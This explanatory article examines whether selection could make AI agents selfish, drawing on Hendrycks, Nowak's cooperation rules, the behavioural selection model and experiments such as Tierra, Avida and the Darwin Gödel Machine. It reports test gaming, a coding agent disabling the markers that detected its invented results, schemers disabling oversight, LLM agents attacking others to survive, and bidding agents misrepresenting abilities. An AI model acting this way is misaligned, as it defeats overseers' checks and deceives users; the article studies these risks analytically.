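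Self-preservation lowers an AI agent's fitness when the people choosing agents want ones they can stop or replace. A hospital whose scheduling agent resisted an update won't buy another from the same company. Resisting an update can also harm the agent's own lineage, if customers who would have stayed for the updated version leave for a competitor. Pacific salmon die soon after spawning because they put all their resources into reproducing once. Similarly, a lineage of AI systems in which each version gives way to a better one could outlast a lineage whose members try to stay in service.

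Whether selection would favour self-interest also depends on the unit of selection. Ending any one session barely affects a popular model's lineage. An instance that annoyed a customer by refusing to close could harm the lineage far more than a few extra minutes of running time would help it.

An agent can preserve itself without any motive to do so. Engineers often install a small program that restarts a service whenever it crashes, so the service keeps running without being aware that it exists. A motive would be more useful in unfamiliar situations. The restarting program can do nothing if someone unplugs the machine, but an agent that wanted to continue might copy itself elsewhere before that happened.

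However, an agent that only wanted to finish its task would be just as resourceful as a self-interested one. The two would behave differently only when the agent's survival no longer helped the task, for example because the work was finished or a better system was ready to take over. The self-interested agent is worse for its owner in these cases, so customers who notice the difference will select against self-interest. Selection could favour the motive itself only if customers overlooked these cases or the agent could spread without customers.

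### Resources and ambition

Gathering resources raises an agent's fitness if it can turn them into copies or better work, but lowers it if customers must pay for everything the agent uses. For instance, in the simulated market that charged agents for every token, selection favoured agents that used fewer tokens.

An investment agent doesn't need ambition to gather money, because it does so at its owner's request. An agent that seeks more than its task requires can eventually benefit, but its work may suffer in the meantime.

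Suppose an agent devotes 10 per cent of its effort for a year to winning contacts and permissions that its task doesn't require. During that year it does 1.2 months' less work than an equally capable rival. If its new influence then makes it 20 per cent more productive, it needs another six months to catch up. An owner who compares the two agents at any time in the first 18 months will find that the ambitious one has done less work. Leading AI models are often replaced sooner than that, so rapid replacement tends to select against ambitions that take a long time to improve an agent's output.

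For ambition to spread, the influence an agent gains must also pass to its successors. Most AI agents are currently more like a civil servant who builds up a department and leaves it to whoever gets the job next. If a company switches to another developer's model, it can give the new model the old one's accounts and permissions, and the old model's lineage gains nothing from having acquired them. This would change if agents could choose or design their own successors, as they do in the late stages of Hendrycks's story. Selection for ambition is therefore much more plausible in those stages than in the early ones.

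An agent can become influential without being ambitious, as in the story of the email assistant. An ambitious agent might also look for opportunities that its owner hadn't thought of. Some owners would welcome that from a sales agent until it began to gain influence over them.

Employers often promote ambitious people despite such risks, because ambitious people tend to work hard. Ambitious AI agents could be favoured for the same reason if persistence and ambition went together, as token use and accuracy did in the simulated market. The hope of advancement gives people a reason to put up with tiring work. An agent doesn't get tired, so developers may be able to train it to persist without making it ambitious. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often on hard tasks and also went beyond what people had authorised. One model isn't enough evidence that the first trait caused the second,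 and going too far to finish a task is different from wanting power.

### When selection favours helping

Selfish agents don't always win in nature either. Hendrycks notes that vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed, and that in some chains of bacteria about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak worked out when selection can produce such behaviour.

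In his basic model, a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give someone else a benefit *b*, both measured in fitness. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. If a population of *N* individuals contains *i* cooperators, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the fitness of a cooperator and of a defector is

f(cooperator) = b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c

f(defector) = bi/(N − 1)

A defector is better off than a cooperator by *c* + *b*/(*N* − 1), however many cooperators there are, so defectors take over. But average fitness is (*b* − *c*)*i*/*N*, which is highest when everyone cooperates (provided that *b* is larger than *c*), so selection in this model makes the whole population worse off.

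Nowak describes five mechanisms that can reverse the result. The last column of the table applies each mechanism's condition to a favour that lowers the giver's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 4.

| Mechanism | Why helping can pay | Condition | If c = 1 and b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | The recipient may carry the same gene for helping | r > c/b | Relatedness above 1/4 |
| Direct reciprocity | The recipient may return the favour | w > c/b | More than a 25% chance of meeting again |
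| Indirect reciprocity | Others help those with a good reputation | q > c/b | More than a 25% chance of knowing a reputation |
| Network reciprocity | Cooperators form clusters and help one another | b/c > k | Fewer than 4 neighbours on average |
| Group selection | Groups of cooperators grow and divide faster | b/c > 1 + n/m | Maximum group size less than 3 times the number of groups |

Here *r* is relatedness, the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent, *w* is the probability that the same two individuals meet again, and *q* is the probability of knowing someone's reputation. The average number of neighbours is *k*, the maximum group size is *n*, and the number of groups is *m*. The condition for group selection holds when selection is weak and groups rarely divide.

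*Evolution of Cooperation* gives the condition for kin selection, known as Hamilton's rule after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, as r > c/b. Here r is the relatedness of the two individuals, c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and b is the number the relative gains. Full brothers have a relatedness of 1/2, so selection favours giving up one offspring for a brother only if he gains more than two. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, whose relatedness is 1/8.

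Hendrycks accidentally reverses Hamilton's rule. He writes that kin selection happens only when the cost-benefit ratio "is greater than relatedness", and that this will not be true between humans and AIs. Their relatedness is close to zero, so almost any costly favour would meet the condition as he words it, and kin selection would favour AIs that sacrifice themselves for us. His conclusion that kin selection won't protect people follows only from the correct rule, which requires the ratio to be less than relatedness.

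Direct reciprocity also depends on how individuals respond to mistakes. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they can retaliate against each other for a long time. A more generous version forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, which is 75 per cent for the favour in the table. Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if it did well and changes it otherwise. Nowak reports that this strategy is better at maintaining cooperation once cooperation is common. AI agents make mistakes too, so forgiving ones could do better in repeated dealings than those that punish every lapse.

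### Would AI agents favour one another over people?

Hendrycks argues that these mechanisms would lead AIs to cooperate with one another and leave people out. He expects reciprocity with people to last only as long as they can benefit AIs, and points out that humans rarely cooperate with ravens. Reciprocity does depend on benefit, but a partner doesn't have to be equally capable to provide it. In parts of Africa, wild birds called honeyguides lead people to bees' nests and eat the wax after the people have taken the honey. People cooperate with them because the birds find nests more easily than people can. AI agents would likewise have a reason to cooperate with people as long as people supplied something hard to get elsewhere, such as electricity, chips or legal permission to operate.

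Reputation could deter cheating especially well among AIs, because copies of a model behave alike. A customer who learns that one copy cheats can refuse to deal with any of them. An agent that cheated people might also lose the trust of other AI agents, but this is less certain. Hendrycks observes that we wouldn't like AIs to treat us as we treat cows. People who eat beef can still have the trust of their neighbours, and an agent that cheats people could likewise keep the trust of other agents.

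His claim that kin selection would make AIs nepotistic towards one another is weaker. He says AIs will have far more kinship with one another than with us. But kin selection favours helping those who are especially likely to share the inherited tendency to help, and two models from rival companies needn't share it just because both are AI models. A cuckoo is more closely related to a warbler than to a beetle, but it still exploits the warbler. Kin selection might lead copies of one model to favour each other, but at the expense of other models as well as people.

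Even between exact copies, whose relatedness is 1, selection favours helping only if the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent accepts a bad price from a supplier because the supplier's sales agent runs on the same model. The supplier, pleased with the deal, orders two more copies of the model, but the retailer finds out and cancels three. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 3, favouring a copy makes the model less common. If the retailer cancelled only one, the model would become more common.

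The purchasing agent might choose the other agent's offer only because the wording resembles its own, which requires no feeling of loyalty. A retailer could test for this bias by having different models present the same offer, and could then correct it without knowing whether the agent had a motive.

Network reciprocity helps neither side much. For it to favour cooperation, an agent that deals with 1,000 others would need to provide benefits more than 1,000 times as large as what it gives up, unless companies restricted it to a few partners.

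Group selection could favour cooperation between AIs and people, depending on who is in the groups. Hendrycks expects AIs to see one another as their group, and compares them to chimpanzees, which help members of their own troop and attack other troops. But under Nowak's rule, group selection favours cooperation most strongly when there are many small groups. If 10,000 companies compete, each with a team of 100 made up of people and AI agents, the ratio of group size to number of groups (n/m) is 0.01. Selection then favours helping a teammate if the benefit to the teammate is more than 1.01 times the loss to the helper. Group selection would not favour cooperation within a single vast group of AIs that had no rivals.

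Mixed teams of people and AI agents would still have to do better than teams made up only of AI agents. Hendrycks acknowledges this, and expects mixed teams to lose unless people add value to them. So the mechanisms support his warning that people will lose their protection if they have nothing left to contribute, but not his picture of AIs as a single tribe.

### Motives that survive training

Selection may also act inside a single model while developers are training it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that training could produce influence-seeking patterns. Developers keep whatever patterns make a model score well. A model that sought influence would try to score well, because developers give more important work to models that do. Its influence-seeking would also be hard to remove, because the model would behave well whenever it expected a test.

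The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, makes this idea more systematic. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, defines the unit of selection as a cognitive pattern, meaning something inside the AI that influences its actions. Training is more likely to preserve a pattern if the actions it causes lead to high reward, and a preserved pattern has influence when people start using the model. To predict which patterns will be present then, researchers trace the consequences of each pattern's actions and look for the patterns that best cause their own selection.

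The post describes three main kinds of pattern that selection could favour. Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake. Schemers want influence in deployment because it will help them gain power for some long-term goal. Kludges are combinations of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as making tests pass or telling users what they like to hear.

A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge might all cheat on a programming exercise in the same way, by writing the expected answers into the program instead of solving the problem. The fitness-seeker would do it for the reward, the schemer to reach deployment, and the kludge because it aims to make tests pass. After deployment, the kludge will probably keep cheating at similar exercises but is unlikely to carry out an unprecedented plan. A capable fitness-seeker might find new ways to secure its reward,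 including manipulating people. A schemer might disable oversight or influence how developers train later models.

If these patterns behave identically in training, selection for behaviour can't favour one over another. The result then depends on which pattern is easiest for training to produce. A simple formula shows how this starting advantage combines with selection:

final odds = starting odds × (relative success per round)ⁿ

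Small differences in training performance could matter more than a large difference in the starting odds. Suppose kludges are at first 90 times as likely as schemers. If both do equally well in training, the odds remain 90 to 1. If schemers do 1 per cent better in each of 500 rounds, they end up about 1.6 times as likely as kludges. If they do 1 per cent worse, kludges end up nearly 14,000 times as likely. This is only a rough picture, because training adjusts one set of weights and doesn't multiply separate patterns.

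Nobody has good estimates of those differences. A schemer has to spend some effort working out how to please its trainers, while a kludge pleases them by habit. But habits may fail on unfamiliar tasks, where a pattern that understands what earns reward can adapt. Varied and demanding training may therefore favour fitness-seekers and schemers more than simple training does.

The follow-up post also acknowledges that the model leaves out causes that could matter more than selection. An AI might change its aims by reflecting on them. Culture explains much of what people want, and the post predicts the same for AI systems once they are coherent enough over long periods to develop something like a culture. Their motives could then change after training, particularly if they had lasting memories, communicated with one another and kept learning.

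There may also be no definite answer to which motive an agent has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses two ways of attributing goals to AI systems, either by finding the goals that best predict a system's behaviour or by looking for internal states that correspond to goals. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. But an agent's owner most needs to know whether it seeks influence when this earns no reward, and whether it acts differently when it believes that nobody is watching, and researchers could still test both.

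Some unintended motives may be fairly easy to manage. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that an unintended preference that takes few resources to satisfy isn't intrinsically dangerous, but becomes dangerous when the AI's best way to satisfy it is to escape its developers' control. The post compares such preferences to hunger, which evolution made powerful but which is now relatively easy to satisfy. Developers could perhaps satisfy a desire for reward by making reward available to an AI that doesn't cheat. This would not work for an insatiable ambition for influence.

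### Is the argument about hidden selfishness circular?

A selfish agent that understood how people select AI systems might pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich agree that such an agent would try to subvert its own domestication. But they object that an agent must already be selfish to have a reason to hide its selfishness, so the argument risks being circular. They add that for the process to be Darwinian, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without prompting developers to select against the trait. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

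The objection succeeds against anyone who uses the deception to explain where selfishness came from. But natural selection explains how a variant spreads, not how it first arises. A bacterium may become resistant to an antibiotic through a chance mutation, then survive when a doctor gives the patient that antibiotic, while bacteria without the resistance die. It isn't circular to say that the antibiotic spread a resistance that already existed. Similarly, self-interest could arise by accident in training, or from imitating human writing, and tests could then remove models with visible faults while missing the one that hides its fault.

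The demand for gradual change is also too strict. Biologists explain the origin of complex organs such as eyes by many small steps, but a single mutation can produce resistance. A language model that can already plan, understand people and lie doesn't need to evolve these abilities again. It would become dangerous if it began to use them for its own survival.

Boudry and Friederich can fairly reply that if one accident produces a fully selfish model, the accident explains more than natural selection does. They also accept that such a sudden catastrophe would be just as serious even if it were not Darwinian. How much selection would contribute after the accident depends on how many of the other models the tests reject. Suppose one model in 1,000 is secretly selfish and always passes, and developers build each new generation from the models that passed. If the tests reject half of the other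 models in each generation, the selfish ones make up about half of the population after ten generations. If the tests reject only 5 per cent of the others, the selfish share is still below 0.2 per cent.

Strict tests that miss a hidden trait can therefore quickly make the trait common, but only if it passes from one generation to the next. Developers who trained every model from scratch would face the original risk of one in 1,000 each time. Even then, new models might inherit the trait if developers trained them on text the old ones wrote.

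## What has selection produced in programs and AI agents so far?

Researchers have evolved simple programs on computers for decades, and have recently begun to do the same with AI agents. In some experiments, programs copy themselves until something deletes them, while in others, benchmark scores determine which agents have descendants. The early programs were a few dozen instructions long, so any elaborate behaviour they later showed must have come from mutation and selection. But an agent built on a language model starts with habits learned from human writing, so it may lie or fight before selection has acted.

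### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions, and put a single program into it. This ancestor, described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. It found the markers at its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory of that size and copied itself there. The programs took turns using the processor. Once they filled about 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting them, generally starting with the oldest, though programs that made many errors were deleted sooner. Copying introduced about one random change for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Nobody scored the programs, so a variant could spread only by leaving more copies.

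Parasites usually appeared in Tierra within the first few million instructions of a run. The first one Ray describes was 45 instructions long and could arise from a single mutation, which turned the marker at the start of the ancestor's copying routine into a second end marker. The mutated program therefore calculated its length as 45, and its offspring lacked the copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but they could use the copying routine of a complete program nearby, because Tierra let programs run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it. The parasites did not harm their hosts directly, but competed with them for memory.

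How much the parasite gained from being short depended on how Ray allotted processor time. If copying takes most of a program's time and all programs get equal turns on the processor, a 45-instruction program can reproduce in about 56 per cent of the time an 80-instruction program needs. If turns are proportional to length, this advantage disappears. Fitness in Tierra was emergent, in that Ray did not specify which programs should win, but his choices about the environment still influenced which ones did.

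Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasite, and a 51-instruction descendant of the parasite evolved a way around it. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and used the parasite's processor time to copy the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. Some descendants of the hyper-parasites could reproduce only next to similar programs, and cheats then invaded these groups. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, report that Ray had expected to spend years adjusting the system, but that complex relationships appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

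Tierra is strong evidence that selfish behaviour, in Hendrycks's sense, can evolve quickly where nobody selects against it. The programs had no motives and no access to human writing, so neither can explain the result. But no customers chose among the programs, so Tierra is weak evidence of how selection works when people can reject what they dislike. Selection in Tierra also didn't always favour greater ability. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

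### Programs that behaved differently under test

In Avida, a similar later system, programs also copy themselves, but those that perform certain small computing tasks run faster and so reproduce faster. The experimenters choose the tasks, which gives them more control over fitness than Ray had.

The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study how programs cope with a high mutation rate, without letting them evolve to reproduce faster. Lehman and colleagues describe how he paused the system at every mutation and measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment. If it was faster than its parent, he deleted it. Reproduction rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the programs the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and reproduced quickly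 everywhere else.

Ofria then varied the test inputs at random, as in the main environment. The programs evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow in a single test, and if it passed, its unmutated offspring were not tested, because Ofria tested only new mutants. Five tests would cut its chance of passing to 1 in 32. But a program that performed the tasks a tenth of the time would still pass all five tests 59 per cent of the time, though its advantage would be smaller. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each lineage in the main population and deleting any program that was about to out-reproduce its ancestors.

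Hendrycks expects capable agents to recognise tests and behave well until the tests end. Ofria's programs did much the same without understanding what a test is. His test removed mutants that were fast everywhere, so those that were fast only outside it survived. AI developers can use a remedy like Ofria's by monitoring agents in use as well as before release. However, Ofria could watch every program and trace its whole ancestry, which few developers can do once customers have copied and modified a model.

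Avida also shows that selection can build a complicated ability from very little. Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded programs for performing logical operations, the hardest of which was determining whether two numbers were equal. In about half the populations, programs evolved that could do this, using 17 to 43 instructions. Improvement was not steady, because some mutations along the way were harmful when they first arose, and two of them halved the program's fitness.

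### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

People control fitness more tightly when they write a fitness function. In experiments by Sara Mitri and colleagues, small wheeled robots earned points for finding food and avoiding poison. Red lights marked both, and a robot could tell them apart only up close. Each robot had a blue light that the others could see. Under conditions expected to favour altruism, the robots evolved to light up beside the food, showing the others where it was. When the robots had to compete, some evolved to light up at the poison instead. In other competitive experiments, some still lit up after finding food but moved behind it, where their rivals couldn't see the light.

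These robots had learned nothing from people, so their misleading signals came from selection alone. Selection also produced honest signals in very similar robots when the conditions rewarded sharing. These results fit the theory of cooperation better than a general rule that selection makes agents deceitful.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave perfect marks to that variant and all its rivals. Selection spreads cheating only if a program that cheats gains more than its competitors, so it could not favour this variant.

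Lehman and colleagues collected 32 such stories from 90 that researchers submitted, choosing them because they were surprising. The collection therefore shows that selection can exploit a badly written score, but not how often it does.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are nearly always impossible to find in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead used testing to judge whether a change is an improvement.

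The experiment began with one coding agent, which combined the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software for running commands and editing files. The model never changed, so only the software around it could evolve. In each round, the system chose a parent from an archive of agents. It favoured agents with high scores and few children, but any agent could be chosen. The parent examined records of its own performance, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code to make a child. The system tested the child on programming problems and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. A run produced 80 agents and took about two weeks on one of the two benchmarks.

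That benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks in existing software projects. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on it, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The model dates from 2024, so these scores are out of date, but Zhang and colleagues' comparisons are still informative. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest agent, one bad change made further progress harder. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored below their own parents, and these drops in score resemble the harmful mutations in Avida.

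The improvements also remained when the model was changed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model, the original software solved 19.0 per cent of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, and the evolved software solved 59.5 per cent. The useful traits were therefore in the software that agents passed on, which included better file-editing tools and a routine that made several attempts and chose the best.

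Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in these agents, but did find cheating in a separate experiment. Claude sometimes wrote that the code had passed a test when it had not run one. The researchers used the system to evolve agents that did this less. To detect invented results, they had the software record each real use of a tool with special markers, then searched the model's own text for the same markers, which would show that it was imitating a record.

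One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it kept inventing results. It had stopped the software from writing the markers used to detect them, despite an instruction not to change those markers. Unlike the program that deleted GenProg's answer files, this agent improved only its own score, so the system would favour it as a parent.

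Selection would have helped this trick spread, but a language model wrote it in a single step. The model may have learned in training that removing a check is one way to pass it. Zhang and colleagues also report that cheating was more frequent when agents could see the checking code. Agents were scored by the same rule either way, so the difference must have begun with the changes the model wrote. In Tierra, by contrast, mutations were random, so any bias towards parasitism had to come from differences in reproduction.

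### Is this close to open evolution?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as evidence that AI research is "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, in which fitness emerges without people setting it. They stress that, besides raising the system's scores, the process improves its ability to write code and hence to modify itself. Boudry replies that people chose both benchmarks, and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. He borrows a comparison from the output of the AI model Claude, in which the Darwin Gödel Machine is like a corn breeder and Tierra is like a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics.

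Boudry is right about who did the selecting. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the agents could not change how the system chose parents or maintained its archive. They left out this ability partly for lack of computing power, and point out that a coding agent could in principle edit that code too. But people can control a selection rule without controlling the evidence it relies on. The agent that removed the markers left the rule alone and changed the evidence. People's control over breeding coding agents is therefore less secure than their control over breeding corn, though the selection still isn't blind.

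*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which agents can also rewrite the procedure by which they modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, guides its search by measuring the productivity of whole clades (an ancestor and all its descendants), according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This resembles Harris's point that a program's own fitness can be a poor guide to the success of its lineage.

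None of these changes alone would produce the ecosystem scenario, because someone still has to supply the tasks and decide what counts as solving them. But the changes could lead to agents that select other agents by their own criteria. Lo and Zhao note that Farmer and Belin predicted this in 1991. Farmer and Belin expected control over the evolution of artificial organisms to pass from people to the organisms. The organisms would then evolve much faster than living things, because they would design their innovations and pass on acquired traits.

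### Selection when scores are noisy

Agents often solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so selection can reward luck. Suppose 100 variants each solve half of all problems in the long run. If a researcher tests each variant on 20 problems, the best score will average about 77 per cent. The winner's descendants will average 50 per cent, because they cannot inherit its luck. The number of offspring varies with luck but not with ability, so the Price equation's selection term for ability is zero on average.

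Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, tried to prevent this. Their system evolves what engineers call an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software around a fixed model. It runs each variant several times per task and calculates the share of attempts that succeed. Let Δₜ be the child's success rate on task t minus its parent's. The child can enter the search only if

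Σ Δₜ > 0 and Σ max(−Δₜ, 0) ≤ δ

The first condition requires a net gain. The second limits the sum of the losses alone to a small tolerance, δ, so that a large gain on some tasks can't offset a large loss on others. The system retests promising children before they can influence later rounds. It also keeps the unsuccessful ones and sometimes merges variants that solve different tasks.

Salesforce researchers tested the method on the company's own agent. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark it evolved on, rose by 7.7 points to 83.2 per cent. On WebArena-Infinity, a set of web tasks, its success rate on real tasks rose from 43.5 to 93.0 per cent after it had evolved only on artificial ones. This is good evidence that the improvement was more than luck or memorisation. The gain of 7.3 points on unseen TerminalWorld tasks is weaker evidence, because it comes from single attempts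 at 41 tasks and amounts to only three more tasks solved.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues say they mean "natural selection" literally, because nobody picks the winners by hand. That is fair in the broad sense of the term, but the selection isn't blind, since the designers of each benchmark decide what counts as success. The limit on losses also depends on the benchmark, so it would preserve an agent's honesty only if dishonesty made the agent fail some of the benchmark's tasks.

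### Language models in a struggle for survival

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents in a simulated world, a 30-by-30 grid modelled on the Sugarscape simulation. Agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and died when they ran out. They could collect energy, share it, send messages, use 150 units to produce an offspring, or kill another agent and take its energy. Their instructions described the world and the possible actions but did not tell them to survive.

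When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced and their numbers grew exponentially. In a harsher trial, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. They ran it once with the usual instructions and once with instructions that presented the situation as a game. In another experiment, they told an agent to fetch treasure, either by a safe route or through lethal poison.

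| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed when the route was safe | Obeyed when the route was lethal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
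| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

The paper's summary emphasises the attack rates of over 80 per cent and the fall in obedience from 100 to 33 per cent. But only GPT-4o attacked that often, and three models obeyed every time even when the route was lethal. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests each model had only six trials per condition.

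Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials, apparently to stay alive, yet always obeyed an order to walk into poison. If it had a general motive to preserve itself, we would expect it to disobey that order. It seems more likely that the model was responding separately to different descriptions, which would also explain why GPT-4o attacked so much less when told that the scenario was a game.

The study measures behaviour the models already had before the simulation began, which Masumori and Ikegami attribute to training on large amounts of text. Although agents died and reproduced, all the agents in a run used the same model and initial instructions, so there were no inherited differences in aggressiveness for selection to act on. To see what selection adds, researchers could give the first agents different instructions, have offspring inherit them, and compare the result with a version in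 which the same number of agents die at random. They could also replace loaded words such as "attack" and "reproduce" with invented ones to find out how much of the behaviour depends on familiar stories about survival.

### Cooperation over ten generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let agents pass on strategies. Each agent began with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents met in random pairs, and one member of each pair decided how much to give the other, who received twice that amount. The giver could see information about the recipient's reputation. After the game, the better-performing half survived, and new agents chose their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Agents that happened to receive in the final round had an advantage, so the researchers ran each game twice, put every agent in that position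 once, and averaged the scores.

According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary of the results, cooperation increased over ten generations among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. Because the rules of survival were the same for all three, the models' existing tendencies must have had a large effect on the outcome. Selection may have amplified those tendencies, or strategies may have drifted towards them as each generation rewrote the last one's. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design can't rule out such drift. They also told the agents that the better-performing half would survive, so an agent could have changed its strategy because it reasoned about that rule.

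The simulated arithmetic market run by Pilgrim and colleagues avoids both problems, because its agents knew nothing about the rules and one version removed agents at random. The prompts' ancestry shows how strong selection was. In the version that charged for tokens, an average of only 1.3 of the 20 founders had descendants in the final population, and 93 per cent of the agents descended from the most successful founder. With random removal, an average of 6.7 founders had descendants, and 32 per cent of the agents descended from the leading one. Both versions replaced about two agents per round, so faster turnover can't explain the difference.

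The result is less clear for the market that fined mistakes. Accuracy rose about half as much under random removal as it did in that market. At face value, the model's habit of writing better prompts could therefore explain half the improvement. Selection probably contributed more than the other half, because the fining market replaced only 0.74 agents per round and so gave the model fewer chances to rewrite prompts. Agents in that market also came to write longer answers, averaging 443 tokens, compared with 383 under random removal, but that difference could easily be chance.

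### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

A single agent can also change for the worse without being part of a population. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid against one another for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on what had happened. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. In another 2026 experiment, by Tian, a language model wrote strategic advice for two sellers, who used the advice to coordinate their prices.

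These results show that competition can reward deception and collusion, just as training on an audience's choices rewarded some false claims in El and Zou's experiment. But the bidding agents adapted as individuals, by a process closer to trial-and-error learning than to natural selection. Language models are also trained on human writing, which includes examples of people exaggerating to win work, so the agents could have exaggerated even without feedback from the market. Researchers could check by asking agents to rewrite their instructions without telling them which bids had won. If exaggeration increased just as much, success in the market could not be the cause of the increase.

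Boudry sets a stricter standard for evolved deception. Deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness would have to be heritable and useful in the environment where selection takes place. Ofria's programs arguably met this standard, since their response to the test was inherited and let them reproduce faster than programs without it. The coding agent that removed the markers did not meet it, because it cheated successfully once rather than outcompeting honest agents over many generations.

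A bidding market could test language-model agents by the same standard. Researchers would start with equal numbers of honest and exaggerating agents and run the market many times in each of two ways. In the first, successful agents would leave exact copies, so the second term of the Price equation would be zero and any consistent change would come from selection. In the second, agents would rewrite their instructions but chance would decide which survived, so any consistent change would come from the model's rewriting. Customers would also need to receive the work they paid for, so that they could stop hiring agents that had exaggerated.

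## What if AI agents could reproduce without human permission?

The programs in Tierra reproduced without anyone's approval, but they stayed inside one simulated computer that Ray could switch off. An AI agent that copied itself across the internet would be much harder to stop. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral". They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they reproduced and competed without supervision, but disagree with him about how close AI is to going feral and how much damage it would then do.

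### From breeding to an ecosystem

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives AutoML-Zero as an example of the breeder scenario in Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's PNAS paper. This system evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some of machine learning's central ideas, but researchers set the tasks and ran the search. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria, so the variants that become common are those best at spreading, lasting, taking resources or getting round restrictions. According to the paper's abstract, which The Living Library reprints, selfish replication then "reliably gives rise to" cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

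A breeder scenario could gradually turn into an ecosystem. KVAB's *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a statement from the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs, notes that agents have begun to manage bank accounts and buy goods. Suppose a company lets a sales agent rent extra servers at busy times. Later the company lets the agent copy itself and lets each copy adjust its own instructions. A copy that earns more than its server costs can pay for another, and a copy that earns less shuts down. The company agreed to all this but no longer approves each copy, and earnings now determine which instructions spread. If the company went bankrupt and its accounts stayed open, the copies could keep multiplying without an owner.

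In their July reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues describe a different route. An agent that deceives people gains leverage over them, which it can use to extend its abilities. These may come to include the ability to "replicate with heritable variation", which would make the ecosystem scenario possible. For example, an agent might trick an employee into giving it an account on another company's server. They don't estimate how likely each step is. Replicating with heritable variation is the most demanding step, because the copies would have to differ and pass on their differences. Selection couldn't act on identical copies, though a million of them would still be a serious security problem.

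Boudry thinks it is plausible that some AI will go feral one day, either by accident or because someone releases it maliciously. He denies only that current techniques are bringing AI close to this, and that it would end the world.

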